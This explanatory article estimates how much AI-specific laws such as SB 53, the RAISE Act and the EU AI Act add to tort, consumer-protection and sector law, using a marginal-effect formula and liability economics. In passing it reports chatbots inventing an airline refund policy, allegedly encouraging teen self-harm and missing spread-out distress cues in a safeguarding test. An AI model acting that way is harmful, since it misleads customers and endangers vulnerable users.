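# Estimating how much safety AI-specific regulation adds to existing law

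## What is the marginal safety effect of an AI rule?

The marginal safety effect of an AI rule is the harm it prevents beyond what other laws and AI developers' ordinary practice would have prevented anyway. It equals the expected harm under existing law alone minus the expected harm once the rule is added, weighting each possible harm by its probability. Regulators ask the same question about seat belts and food labels. The question matters for AI because many older laws already apply to AI systems and legislatures keep adding more. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law.

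Background law is law that applies to AI but was not written for it. It includes tort law (the rules on when someone must pay for harm they cause to another), consumer protection, data protection, anti-discrimination law, criminal law, and sector rules, such as those for medicine or banking. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators had applied sector rules to AI in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT.

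For example, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI built its database by scraping billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. Plaintiffs sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and privacy laws in several other states, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that the case ended in a $50 million settlement. The Illinois act dates from 2008 and applies to private companies that collect face scans or fingerprints by any means.

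AI-specific regulation consists of statutes and rules whose duties apply specifically to AI systems, models or their developers. Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. As a rough test, a statute is AI-specific if no duty remains once every reference to AI is removed. Some laws are borderline. California amended its consumer privacy act to confirm that it covers personal information in the output of AI systems, and part of Utah's AI Policy Act clarifies how existing law covers AI in licensed professions. These provisions mention AI but mostly leave existing duties unchanged, so they are best treated as clarifications of background law.

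Five AI-specific rules come up most often in arguments about added safety:

- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems and puts separate obligations on providers of general-purpose models.
- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) publish and follow a safety framework, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.
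- New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on frontier developers from 1 January 2027; Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit; according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028.
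- New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

### Total effect, marginal effect and the baseline

A rule's total effect is all the harm that people avoid by doing what it requires. Its marginal effect excludes the harm they would have avoided without the rule, so it can be much smaller. In May 2024, for example, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new light vehicles (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The total effect includes every crash that the brakes prevent. But twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to make such braking standard by 2022, so many new cars would have had it anyway. The marginal effect comes from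 the remaining cars, and from any safety gained by setting a tougher standard than the carmakers had promised.

The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a handbook for officials who write EU impact assessments, describes it as a "no-policy-change" scenario that includes all the relevant national, EU and global measures expected to stay in force. The Commission also warns against using today's situation as the baseline. Its example is a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If total mileage stays flat, emissions fall by about 10%. If mileage would have grown by 20% anyway, emissions rise by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the rule had failed, although emissions would have risen by 20% without it. AI use is growing much faster than car mileage, so this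 kind of comparison is more likely to mislead for AI rules, and harm from AI may well rise even after a rule that works.

A baseline has to account for how existing law is enforced, because a law prevents little until someone enforces it. Illinois's biometric act was in force the whole time Clearview was collecting photographs, and it cost the company money only after people sued. An analyst who assumes full compliance with existing law will overstate how safe the baseline is and make any new rule look redundant. The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone will comply with the new rule and that regulators will neglect the old ones.

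Voluntary practice belongs in the baseline for the same reason. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The bill behind the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the finding almost word for word. Both legislatures therefore justified their bills by the developers that lag behind and the uneven quality of reporting.

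Voluntary practice is also the part of the baseline most likely to change. A developer can withdraw a promise when a competitor gets ahead, so a rule that changes nothing this year may stop the developer from backing out next year. Safety practices may also spread without a rule, as with the brakes, in which case a rule only speeds up their adoption. Some firms adopt safety measures in the hope of heading off legislation, so a baseline with no rule differs from one with no prospect of a rule.

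### The decomposition

Five quantities and a correction are enough to write the marginal effect down:

**Marginal effect = B × r × (u1 − u0) × e − D**

- B is baseline expected harm: the harm to expect under background law before crediting anyone with the particular safety measure that the rule requires.
- r is the share of that harm that arises from conduct the rule covers.
- u0 is uptake without the rule, meaning the share of covered conduct that already follows the measure, whether from fear of lawsuits or by choice.
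- u1 is uptake with the rule.
- e is the share of harm that the measure prevents when people follow it.
- D is harm that the rule displaces to somewhere else or adds.

Suppose B is 100 units of harm a year and r is 0.4, so covered conduct accounts for 40 units. The measure halves the harm from conduct that follows it (e = 0.5), and nothing moves elsewhere (D = 0). If 60% of covered conduct follows the measure without the rule (u0 = 0.6), the measure already prevents 40 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 units. If 90% follows it with the rule (u1 = 0.9), the measure prevents 40 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18 units. The rule's marginal effect is therefore 6 units. An analyst who ignores existing uptake would credit the rule with all 18, three times its actual effect.

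The numbers are invented, and the formula is simpler than the world in ways that can matter as much as the inputs.

Using recorded harm as B without adjustment understates the rule's marginal effect, because people who already follow the measure have reduced that harm. If the 40 units are what is left after 60% uptake, the harm from covered conduct with no uptake would have been 40 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57, and the rule's marginal effect is 57 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 8.6.

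The formula also treats all covered conduct as equally dangerous, but firms that comply only when a law compels them may be the careless ones. If the 30% of conduct that the rule shifts carries 60% of the covered harm, the marginal effect doubles to 12. If the dangerous operators are among the 10% who ignore the rule, and the conduct that the rule shifts carries only a tenth of the harm, the effect falls to 2. Uptake should therefore be weighted by risk, because a count of compliant companies can overstate or understate the effect.

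Finally, a rule can improve how developers carry out a measure they already follow. The Illinois audit is easiest to understand this way, since most of the developers it covers already have frameworks. If outside checking raised e from 0.5 to 0.6 for everyone who follows the measure, the example would give 40 × (0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 9.6 instead of 6. A quarter of the 9.6 comes from developers who were already following the measure.

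### What the disputes are about

People who argue over new AI law often seem to disagree about one thing, whether regulation works. Put into the formula, their claims turn out to be about different terms. Starting from the worked example, each of the usual objections can shrink the effect to about 1 by itself:

| Claim | What changes | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| (worked example) | nothing | 6 |
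| "Existing law suffices" | u0 is 0.85 instead of 0.6 | 1 |
| "Rules are paper": few comply | u1 is 0.65 instead of 0.9 | 1 |
| "Rules are paper": complying does little | e is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "Rules push activity elsewhere" | D is 5 instead of 0 | 1 |

The claim that existing law suffices is a claim that u0 is high. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urges state lawmakers to take stock of their existing regulatory tools before writing new ones, and contrasts Utah's clarifying approach with Colorado's new duties. The legislative findings in California and New York partly support this view, since they acknowledge that the leading developers were already publishing frameworks. But SB 53 requires developers both to publish a framework and to follow it, and u0 could be near 1 for publishing and much lower for following the framework under commercial pressure.

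The complaint that rules exist only on paper has two versions. In the first, u1 is low because nobody checks compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of the California law will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state Attorney General's suspicions. The Cato Institute paper also doubts that states can enforce new AI laws, because governments often lack technical staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a stronger federal standard, while Cato wants restraint. A low u1 supports either position, depending on whether one thinks a legislature could raise it by paying for inspectors.

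In the other version, people comply but it does little good, so e is low. Wang and colleagues think this is what usually happens with rules aimed at general-purpose models. A single model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen tenants. These uses have little in common apart from technical properties such as training compute, so regulators end up regulating those properties, with rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The argument is strongest for everyday harms, which depend heavily on where and how someone uses the model. It is weaker for the dangers that the frontier statutes single out, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, where the model's own capability is a large part of the risk. Illinois raises a separate worry about e. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits there will confirm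 whether companies comply with their own standards. That could raise u1 considerably while leaving e at whatever level each developer chose.

Wang and colleagues' argument also applies to r, because a rule whose targets are chosen by a poor proxy will miss some of the harm. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in the same findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. If they do, r will fall over time under a fixed threshold, however well the covered companies behave.

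The claim that rules push activity elsewhere is about D. The European Commission lists substitution effects among the indirect costs of regulation, for instance when buyers turn to alternative sources of supply. With AI, a developer might relocate, or a user might switch to a model the rule doesn't cover. Moving to another American state seems unlikely to help a developer escape the state frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will deploy their models in those states and everywhere else. A user's switch to a foreign or smaller model is harder to rule out. D can also be negative, which raises the estimate of the rule's benefit. For example, a developer that tightens its security to satisfy California will probably not loosen it for customers in Texas.

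Some arguments about innovation also bear on D. If a rule delays a diagnostic tool that would have saved lives, those deaths are harm that the rule added, so they count in D. Most of the Cato paper concerns opportunity cost, the products and growth that regulation may prevent. Lost profits and slower growth are not safety effects, so they stay out of D unless an analyst explicitly sets them against safety benefits.

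Critics sometimes make all of these objections to the same law. High u0 and low u1 are compatible, but the paper objection and the displacement objection are in tension, because a rule that requires nothing gives developers no reason to leave. To hold both, a critic has to think that the rule burdens developers heavily and protects people very little. This is possible, since pointless paperwork exists, but it needs its own evidence.

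## What does existing law already do about harm from AI?

Under existing law, many people harmed by AI can already sue or file a complaint. Families can sue the maker of a chatbot, a state attorney general can take a company to court over false claims of safety, and the regulators of cars, medical devices, lending and hiring keep their powers when a product contains AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a joint statement by the heads of four US agencies that civil rights and consumer protection law has no "AI exemption". How many companies take safety measures because of these laws depends on who can bring a case, what they can win and how long it takes.

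### Negligence, product liability and the chatbot suits

Negligence law applies when someone fails to take reasonable care and the failure harms a person to whom they owed that care. Product liability law applies when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings hurts someone. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. In either case, the injured person or their family can sue for compensation and sometimes punitive damages.

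These doctrines handle some AI cases easily. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm cites the case as evidence that ordinary law can handle such cases in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. The law did work here, but the passenger won only about 800 Canadian dollars, and few people would go to a tribunal for that amount.

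Suicides are much harder cases for existing law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to fictional personas, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and let the product liability claims go ahead. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

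In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled with Garcia. ABC 17 News reported that they had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The best-known US ruling that a chatbot can be a product is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge, in a case that ended without a verdict.

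The suits against OpenAI are still going. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and other families followed. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge joined 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. Of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion, five allege wrongful death, of people aged 16 to 48, and four include a claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

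OpenAI disputes that these doctrines apply to it. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company has asked a federal court to rule that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that by October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230, the US statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, covers text that an AI system writes.

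The suits may have made people safer by deterring harmful conduct. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, a year after Garcia sued. But California had passed a law on companion chatbots a month earlier, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into the industry that September, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuit alone.

### Consumer protection and Florida's suit

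Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive trade practices. The FTC enforces the federal statute, and state attorneys general enforce their states' statutes. An attorney general can sue without an injured client, and for a deception claim needs to show only that a statement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. The remedies are also broader than in a private suit, since the state can seek a penalty for each violation and a court order to stop the practice.

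Florida's case against OpenAI tests how far existing law reaches. The first four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by releasing ChatGPT without adequate testing, warnings or age checks; that it acted unconscionably by offering users, including children, take-it-or-leave-it terms; and that it deceived the public with assurances of safety. In the fourth count, Florida argues that collecting data from under-13s without a parent's consent breaches the federal children's privacy statute, and it sues over that breach as an unfair practice under state law rather than under the federal statute itself.

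The other six counts use older legal claims: negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In the design claim, Florida argues that ordinary users wouldn't expect a chatbot to offer unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could feasibly have built a safer one. The state also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in nine of the ten counts.

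The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful even if the company didn't know but should have. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation per user, the penalty for a million users could reach $10 billion. The state has to win first, and courts may well count violations differently, but a company can't dismiss a penalty that large as a cost of doing business.

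A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share the same lawyers, that their complaints contain long identical passages, and that they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

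Enforcement can also weaken without any change in the law. In 2024 the FTC ordered the AI writing company Rytr to stop selling a tool that generated customer reviews, because the agency thought the tool would flood the market with fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside.

### Sector regulators and discrimination law

Sector regulators enforce narrower duties, and some of these regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Anti-discrimination law applies in two of the four areas below, credit and employment.

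| Area | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it in the US | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The maker intends the software to diagnose or treat a condition | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Refusal of clearance, warning letters, recalls |
| Vehicles | A safety defect, or breach of a safety standard or reporting duty | NHTSA | Recalls, civil penalties |
| Credit | Discrimination in lending, or a refusal without accurate reasons | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, state attorneys general, borrowers | Damages, penalties, changed practices |
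| Employment | Discrimination, including a test that screens out a protected group without good reason | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), state agencies, applicants | Back pay, damages, court orders |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has the clearest record of applying existing law to AI. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later recalled its fleet, paid the agency $1.5 million and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after the crash. The recall and both penalties came under general vehicle-safety and criminal law.

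Makers can avoid medical device regulation by describing their software differently. A tool that only drafts clinical notes can fall outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. Texas used consumer protection law to deal with one such tool. Pieces Technologies had advertised a very low error rate for software that summarised patients' records in hospitals, and in September 2024 it settled with the state, paying no fine but promising accurate disclosures for five years.

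In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose underwriting model scored applicants partly by the default rate at their college. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers and that Earnest had never tested the model for this effect.

In employment, the EEOC settled in 2023 with a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. *Mobley v. Workday* is the bigger test because Derek Mobley sued the software vendor rather than the employers who rejected him. In July 2024 a federal court in California accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let older applicants across the country join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The 2024 ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, although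 Hilbert describes it as holding a company liable.

Many of these claims depend on "disparate impact", the doctrine that a neutral-looking test can be unlawful because of its results. The doctrine matters for AI because plaintiffs can rarely prove discriminatory intent behind a model's decisions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, but applicants and states can still sue under the same statutes.

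### The EU's liability rules are changing

In the European Union, existing law is about to get stricter. A new Product Liability Directive, replacing rules from 1985, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether software counts as one. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

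A manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from things under its control, including updates and missing security updates. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

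The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people suing for fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and a presumption that a breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool therefore still depends on national fault rules and discrimination law, while someone physically injured by the same software gets the new presumptions.

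An estimate of what the EU AI Act adds in 2028 has to use a baseline in which the Product Liability Directive applies and the AI Act does not. There is considerable uncertainty in that baseline, because national legislatures must first write the Directive into their own law and its effect will take years to show up in court.

### Legal gap mapping

Legal gap mapping is a method for finding where a new rule could add to existing law. The analyst lists harms from a database of recorded incidents or from a forecast, then asks which existing duty, if any, covers each one, who can enforce that duty and how fast. Harms that existing law doesn't handle fall into three groups: those with no rule, those with a rule but no enforcer, and those with a rule that works too slowly. The cases above and one from Britain give a small example.

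| Harm | Existing duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot invents a refund policy | Negligence | Covered, if the customer bothers to claim |
| A hiring tool screens out a protected group | Employment discrimination law | Rule, but the federal enforcer has stepped back |
| A teenager kills himself after long chatbot conversations | Negligence, product liability | Rule, but too slow |
| A general-purpose assistant encourages self-harm in the UK | Online Safety Act, which has not reached such assistants | No rule |

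The British entry comes from Peart and colleagues, who note that the Act applies to some generative AI services but that its narrow definitions have so far excluded general-purpose assistants. "No rule" here means that no regulator's rule applies. A family could still try a negligence claim, so the labels depend on which duties the analyst counts.

Sorting the gaps is useful because each kind needs a different fix. Where there is no rule, only a legislature or a court willing to make new law can supply one. Where no one enforces the rule, giving the existing agency money or instructions might do as much as a new statute, and a new statute that relies on the same agency will probably fail for the same reason. The best argument for duties that apply before harm happens is that some existing rules act too slowly.

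Mapping existing law can also show which powers are unused. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024) describes a search of federal statutes that found more than 80 actions the executive branch could take without Congress. One was to require federal contractors, who employ roughly a fifth of US workers, to test automated employment systems before using them. Klarman and Conner concede that all the actions together would not be enough. Their list dates from July 2024, and the administration that took office six months later wanted less AI regulation.

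The method's weakness is that a map records whether a duty exists, while safety depends on whether companies change their behavior because of it. Peart and colleagues provide a rare way to see the difference. They worked with three community mental health support workers to script a 21-turn everyday conversation in which a user drops hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, and ran it more than 7,400 times on six models from five developers. When the hints came together in one message, four of the models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) met the workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations, but they did so in only 3–6% when the same hints were spread out. Two Claude models met it in 59–87% of conversations with the hints spread out.

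The American developers in that test all face the same negligence law, and a gap map would mark all of them as covered. But their products differ enormously, and OpenAI, which faces the most lawsuits, is in the weaker group. The test used the standard of three British support workers, not a legal one, and a poor score is not an injury. Still, if liability alone were pushing every company towards the same level of care, the spread should be smaller. A new rule could add a good deal by raising the other products to the level of the best, provided it required the right thing. The companion-chatbot laws in California and New York don't, because they require a response to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the hints in the test script are less direct.

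Recorded incidents are also a poor sample of harms. Hilbert points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every count is a minimum. A map of recorded cases will be most informative about harms people already sue over, and least informative about catastrophes that have not happened.

### The case that general law is enough

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, is the fullest recent defence of relying on existing law for AI. Dickinson claims that tort, contract, due process and criminal law are as ready for AI as they were for earlier technologies, because they govern conduct and harm whatever tool someone uses ("Fraud is still fraud"). General rules also cover machines that nobody has invented yet, so they don't need rewriting whenever the technology changes, as a statute about a particular technology does.

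Several arguments support this. Legislators have to write rules based on guesses about where a technology is going, before anyone knows what the problems are, whereas judges rule on disputes that have already happened, and each ruling adds a little to the law. Amending rules is so slow and legally risky that agencies leave old ones in place. Large firms help write technology rules and can afford to comply with them, while small competitors can't. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky left the state. Chisholm adds that regulators err towards caution because they hear about the people a drug kills but never about the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

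Events of the past two years have strengthened the case for relying on existing law more than its advocates have claimed. Garcia reached a settlement with Google, families brought more than a dozen suits against OpenAI, and nine states followed with suits of their own. None of this required a US legislature to pass an AI statute. If the threat of losing those cases is already changing how companies design chatbots, then companies are adopting more safety measures without a new rule than it appears, and the safety added by a new chatbot law is correspondingly small.

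Much of the argument, though, is about the drawbacks of new law, not the strength of existing law. Regulatory capture and obsolete rules are reasons to expect that a statute would do little good or add harm, but they don't show that lawsuits make companies careful. The history is also selective. Dickinson traces scares over magazines, elevators and video games. Chisholm's list of past panics includes automobiles and airplanes, but legislatures later created dedicated safety regulators for both, and few people now want to abolish them.

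Hilbert offers a counterexample from aviation. Hijacking a plane was already a serious crime in the United States when the government made passenger screening compulsory in 1973, and hijackings fell from dozens a year to almost none. An agreement that the US and Cuba signed that February to prosecute or return hijackers probably contributed, but it is hard to believe that criminal law alone would have caused such a drop.

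### Delay, proof and fragmented authority

Hilbert is a useful critic because he agrees with much of Dickinson's position. He thinks existing doctrine is enough for most AI cases and wants no new legal categories. But he finds four gaps: dividing blame among the many companies behind one system, proving fault when a model is opaque, handling harms that appear only after release, and providing remedies in time.

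Delay is the easiest of these to see. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, their case is still pending. It concerns GPT-4o, and by April 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Hilbert compares this pace with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people a week. The figure counts people with these signs whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure how many the product harmed, but it gives an idea of how many people use the product while a court considers an earlier version.

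Settlements further delay the learning through court rulings that Dickinson and Chisholm both rely on. The settlement with Garcia's family left other families without a final ruling on whether a chatbot is a product or what a safe one would look like. A company that expects to lose on a point of law has a good reason to settle before a court decides it. The social media litigation suggests how long a ruling can take when the parties don't settle. A 2023 suit against Meta and Google produced a jury verdict, with punitive damages, only in 2026.

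The next obstacle is that a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove what the developer should have done differently. With a model of billions of parameters, this takes expert auditors and, ideally, access to the company's systems. Hilbert proposes presuming a system defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so that the company must show it took care. The EU's new Directive does something similar, and in a few years comparing European and American cases may show how much difference the presumption makes.

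Authority is also scattered. Each agency with enforcement powers covers only some uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but can't order a recall or set conditions on a release. Chisholm considers this dispersal a strength, because thousands of judges learn more than one rulemaker does. But nine state courts may rule differently on the same chatbot, and the order that Florida wants would let a single trial judge decide when OpenAI may build its next model. If granted, that injunction would restrict a frontier developer more, and with much less notice, than California's SB 53 does, although advocates of regulatory restraint usually assume that general law is the lighter burden.

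Chisholm allows for rules that apply before anyone is hurt, if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the problem. Rules on chatbot harms can meet that test only with evidence that lawsuits are failing to change what companies build, and nobody has measured this well yet. The test is easier to meet for dangers that would leave no one to sue, or no defendant able to pay damages.

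## When should regulation add safety to liability, in theory?

Economists who study accidents usually treat liability and safety regulation as two ways to get firms to take precautions. Under liability, a court makes the injurer pay after harm occurs (ex post), and firms take care to avoid paying. Safety regulation requires precautions before any harm occurs (ex ante). If the threat of lawsuits already led firms to take every precaution worth taking, a safety rule would add costs but no worthwhile precautions. Theoretical work on what a rule adds is therefore mostly about where liability falls short.

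### Shavell's four determinants

Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal article 1984). He argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions, which favours liability. A firm that fears lawsuits uses what it knows to choose precautions, while a regulator has to guess which ones are worth their cost. AI developers know far more than any agency about how they trained a model and what it did in testing. Their advantage is smaller for the worst harms, because government laboratories probably know more than a software company about which steps in making a pathogen are hard. California's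 SB 53 partly avoids the need for regulators to guess by letting each developer choose its own measures, so it does little to improve a poor framework.

Inability to pay favours regulation, because a firm has no reason to fear damages beyond what it owns.

The case for regulation is also stronger when a company may escape being sued for the harm it causes. If a terrorist group gets help from a chatbot, investigators may never learn which model it used. If a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, each may lose too little to sue. A slow harm may surface only after the company has closed. Ordinary chatbot cases are easier to bring because the victim's family has the conversation logs and knows which company made the chatbot.

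Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because regulators check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, while the negligence rule applies only after harm occurs (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them, which would not be feasible for every business that puts a chatbot on its website.

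Shavell concludes that liability should mainly control the activities behind typical torts, while direct rules should constrain serious hazards to health or the environment. AI creates both kinds of risk. Inventing a refund policy, as an airline chatbot might, is a typical tort, while helping someone build a biological weapon is a serious hazard to health.

### The firm that can't pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages for a harm it caused. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

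Let H be the harm from an accident, A the firm's assets, c the cost of a precaution, and Δp the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the accident. The precaution reduces expected harm by Δp × H, so it is worthwhile for society if c is below that amount. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm only up to the value of its assets, so it takes the precaution only if c is below Δp × min(A, H).

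Suppose H is $1,000bn, A is $100bn, Δp is 0.001 and c is $0.4bn. The precaution's benefit to society is 0.001 × 1,000 = $1bn, well above its cost. The firm gains only 0.001 × 100 = $0.1bn, so it skips the precaution. A rule requiring the precaution would prevent $1bn of expected harm that liability would not.

The firm would need $400bn in assets before it took the precaution voluntarily. If it also had only a 50% chance of being sued, it would need $800bn.

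The incentive depends on everything the owners stand to lose, not just the developer's cash. A developer worth $500bn, all of which the accident would wipe out, has an incentive of $0.5bn and would take the precaution. High valuations therefore weaken the judgment-proof argument for regulating AI, at least for a harm of this size. The argument still applies in some cases, because a severe pandemic could cost many times $1,000bn and a smaller developer can be worth far less than $400bn.

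The liability rule also matters. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays no damages, so taking the precaution saves it the entire expected liability, not just the part removed by lowering the risk. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of an accident from 0.005 to 0.004. If courts would treat the precaution as due care, taking it saves the firm 0.005 × $100bn = $0.5bn, and the firm takes it. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. But if the chance without the precaution were 0.002, the saving would be only $0.2bn, and the firm would skip the precaution under either rule.

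Shavell also finds that firms take on too much risky activity when they bear only part of the harm they might cause. For example, a utility might build a nuclear plant because it can't lose more than its assets. Safety regulation doesn't fix this, since a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it causes. A law like SB 53 might make each frontier model safer without giving developers a reason to train fewer.

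### Can liability be repaired?

The law professor Gabriel Weil replies that these are defects in current liability law that lawmakers and courts could fix. His proposals include strict liability for dangerous AI systems, punitive damages after near misses, and compulsory insurance.

Under strict liability, plaintiffs do not have to prove fault, and firms have a reason to take even precautions that no outsider would have thought to demand. But in the example, strict liability gives a judgment-proof firm an incentive of $0.1bn to take precautions, compared with $0.5bn under negligence. Strict liability does better when a court could not have recognised that a precaution was missing, as may usually be true with frontier models, because negligence then gives no incentive to take it.

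Punitive damages for near misses can directly reduce the gap between the firm's incentive to take a precaution and the precaution's benefit to society. A near miss here is an accident small enough for the developer to pay for, caused by the kind of failure that could have led to a catastrophe. In the example, the gap is $0.9bn. If the precaution also makes a near miss two percentage points less likely, extra damages of $45bn per near miss would close the gap (0.02 × 45 = 0.9), and the firm could pay them out of its $100bn.

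Getting a court to award it would be difficult. A jury would have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, so a punitive award of $45bn would need about $5bn of ordinary damages. The method also fails for any catastrophe that happens without an earlier near miss.

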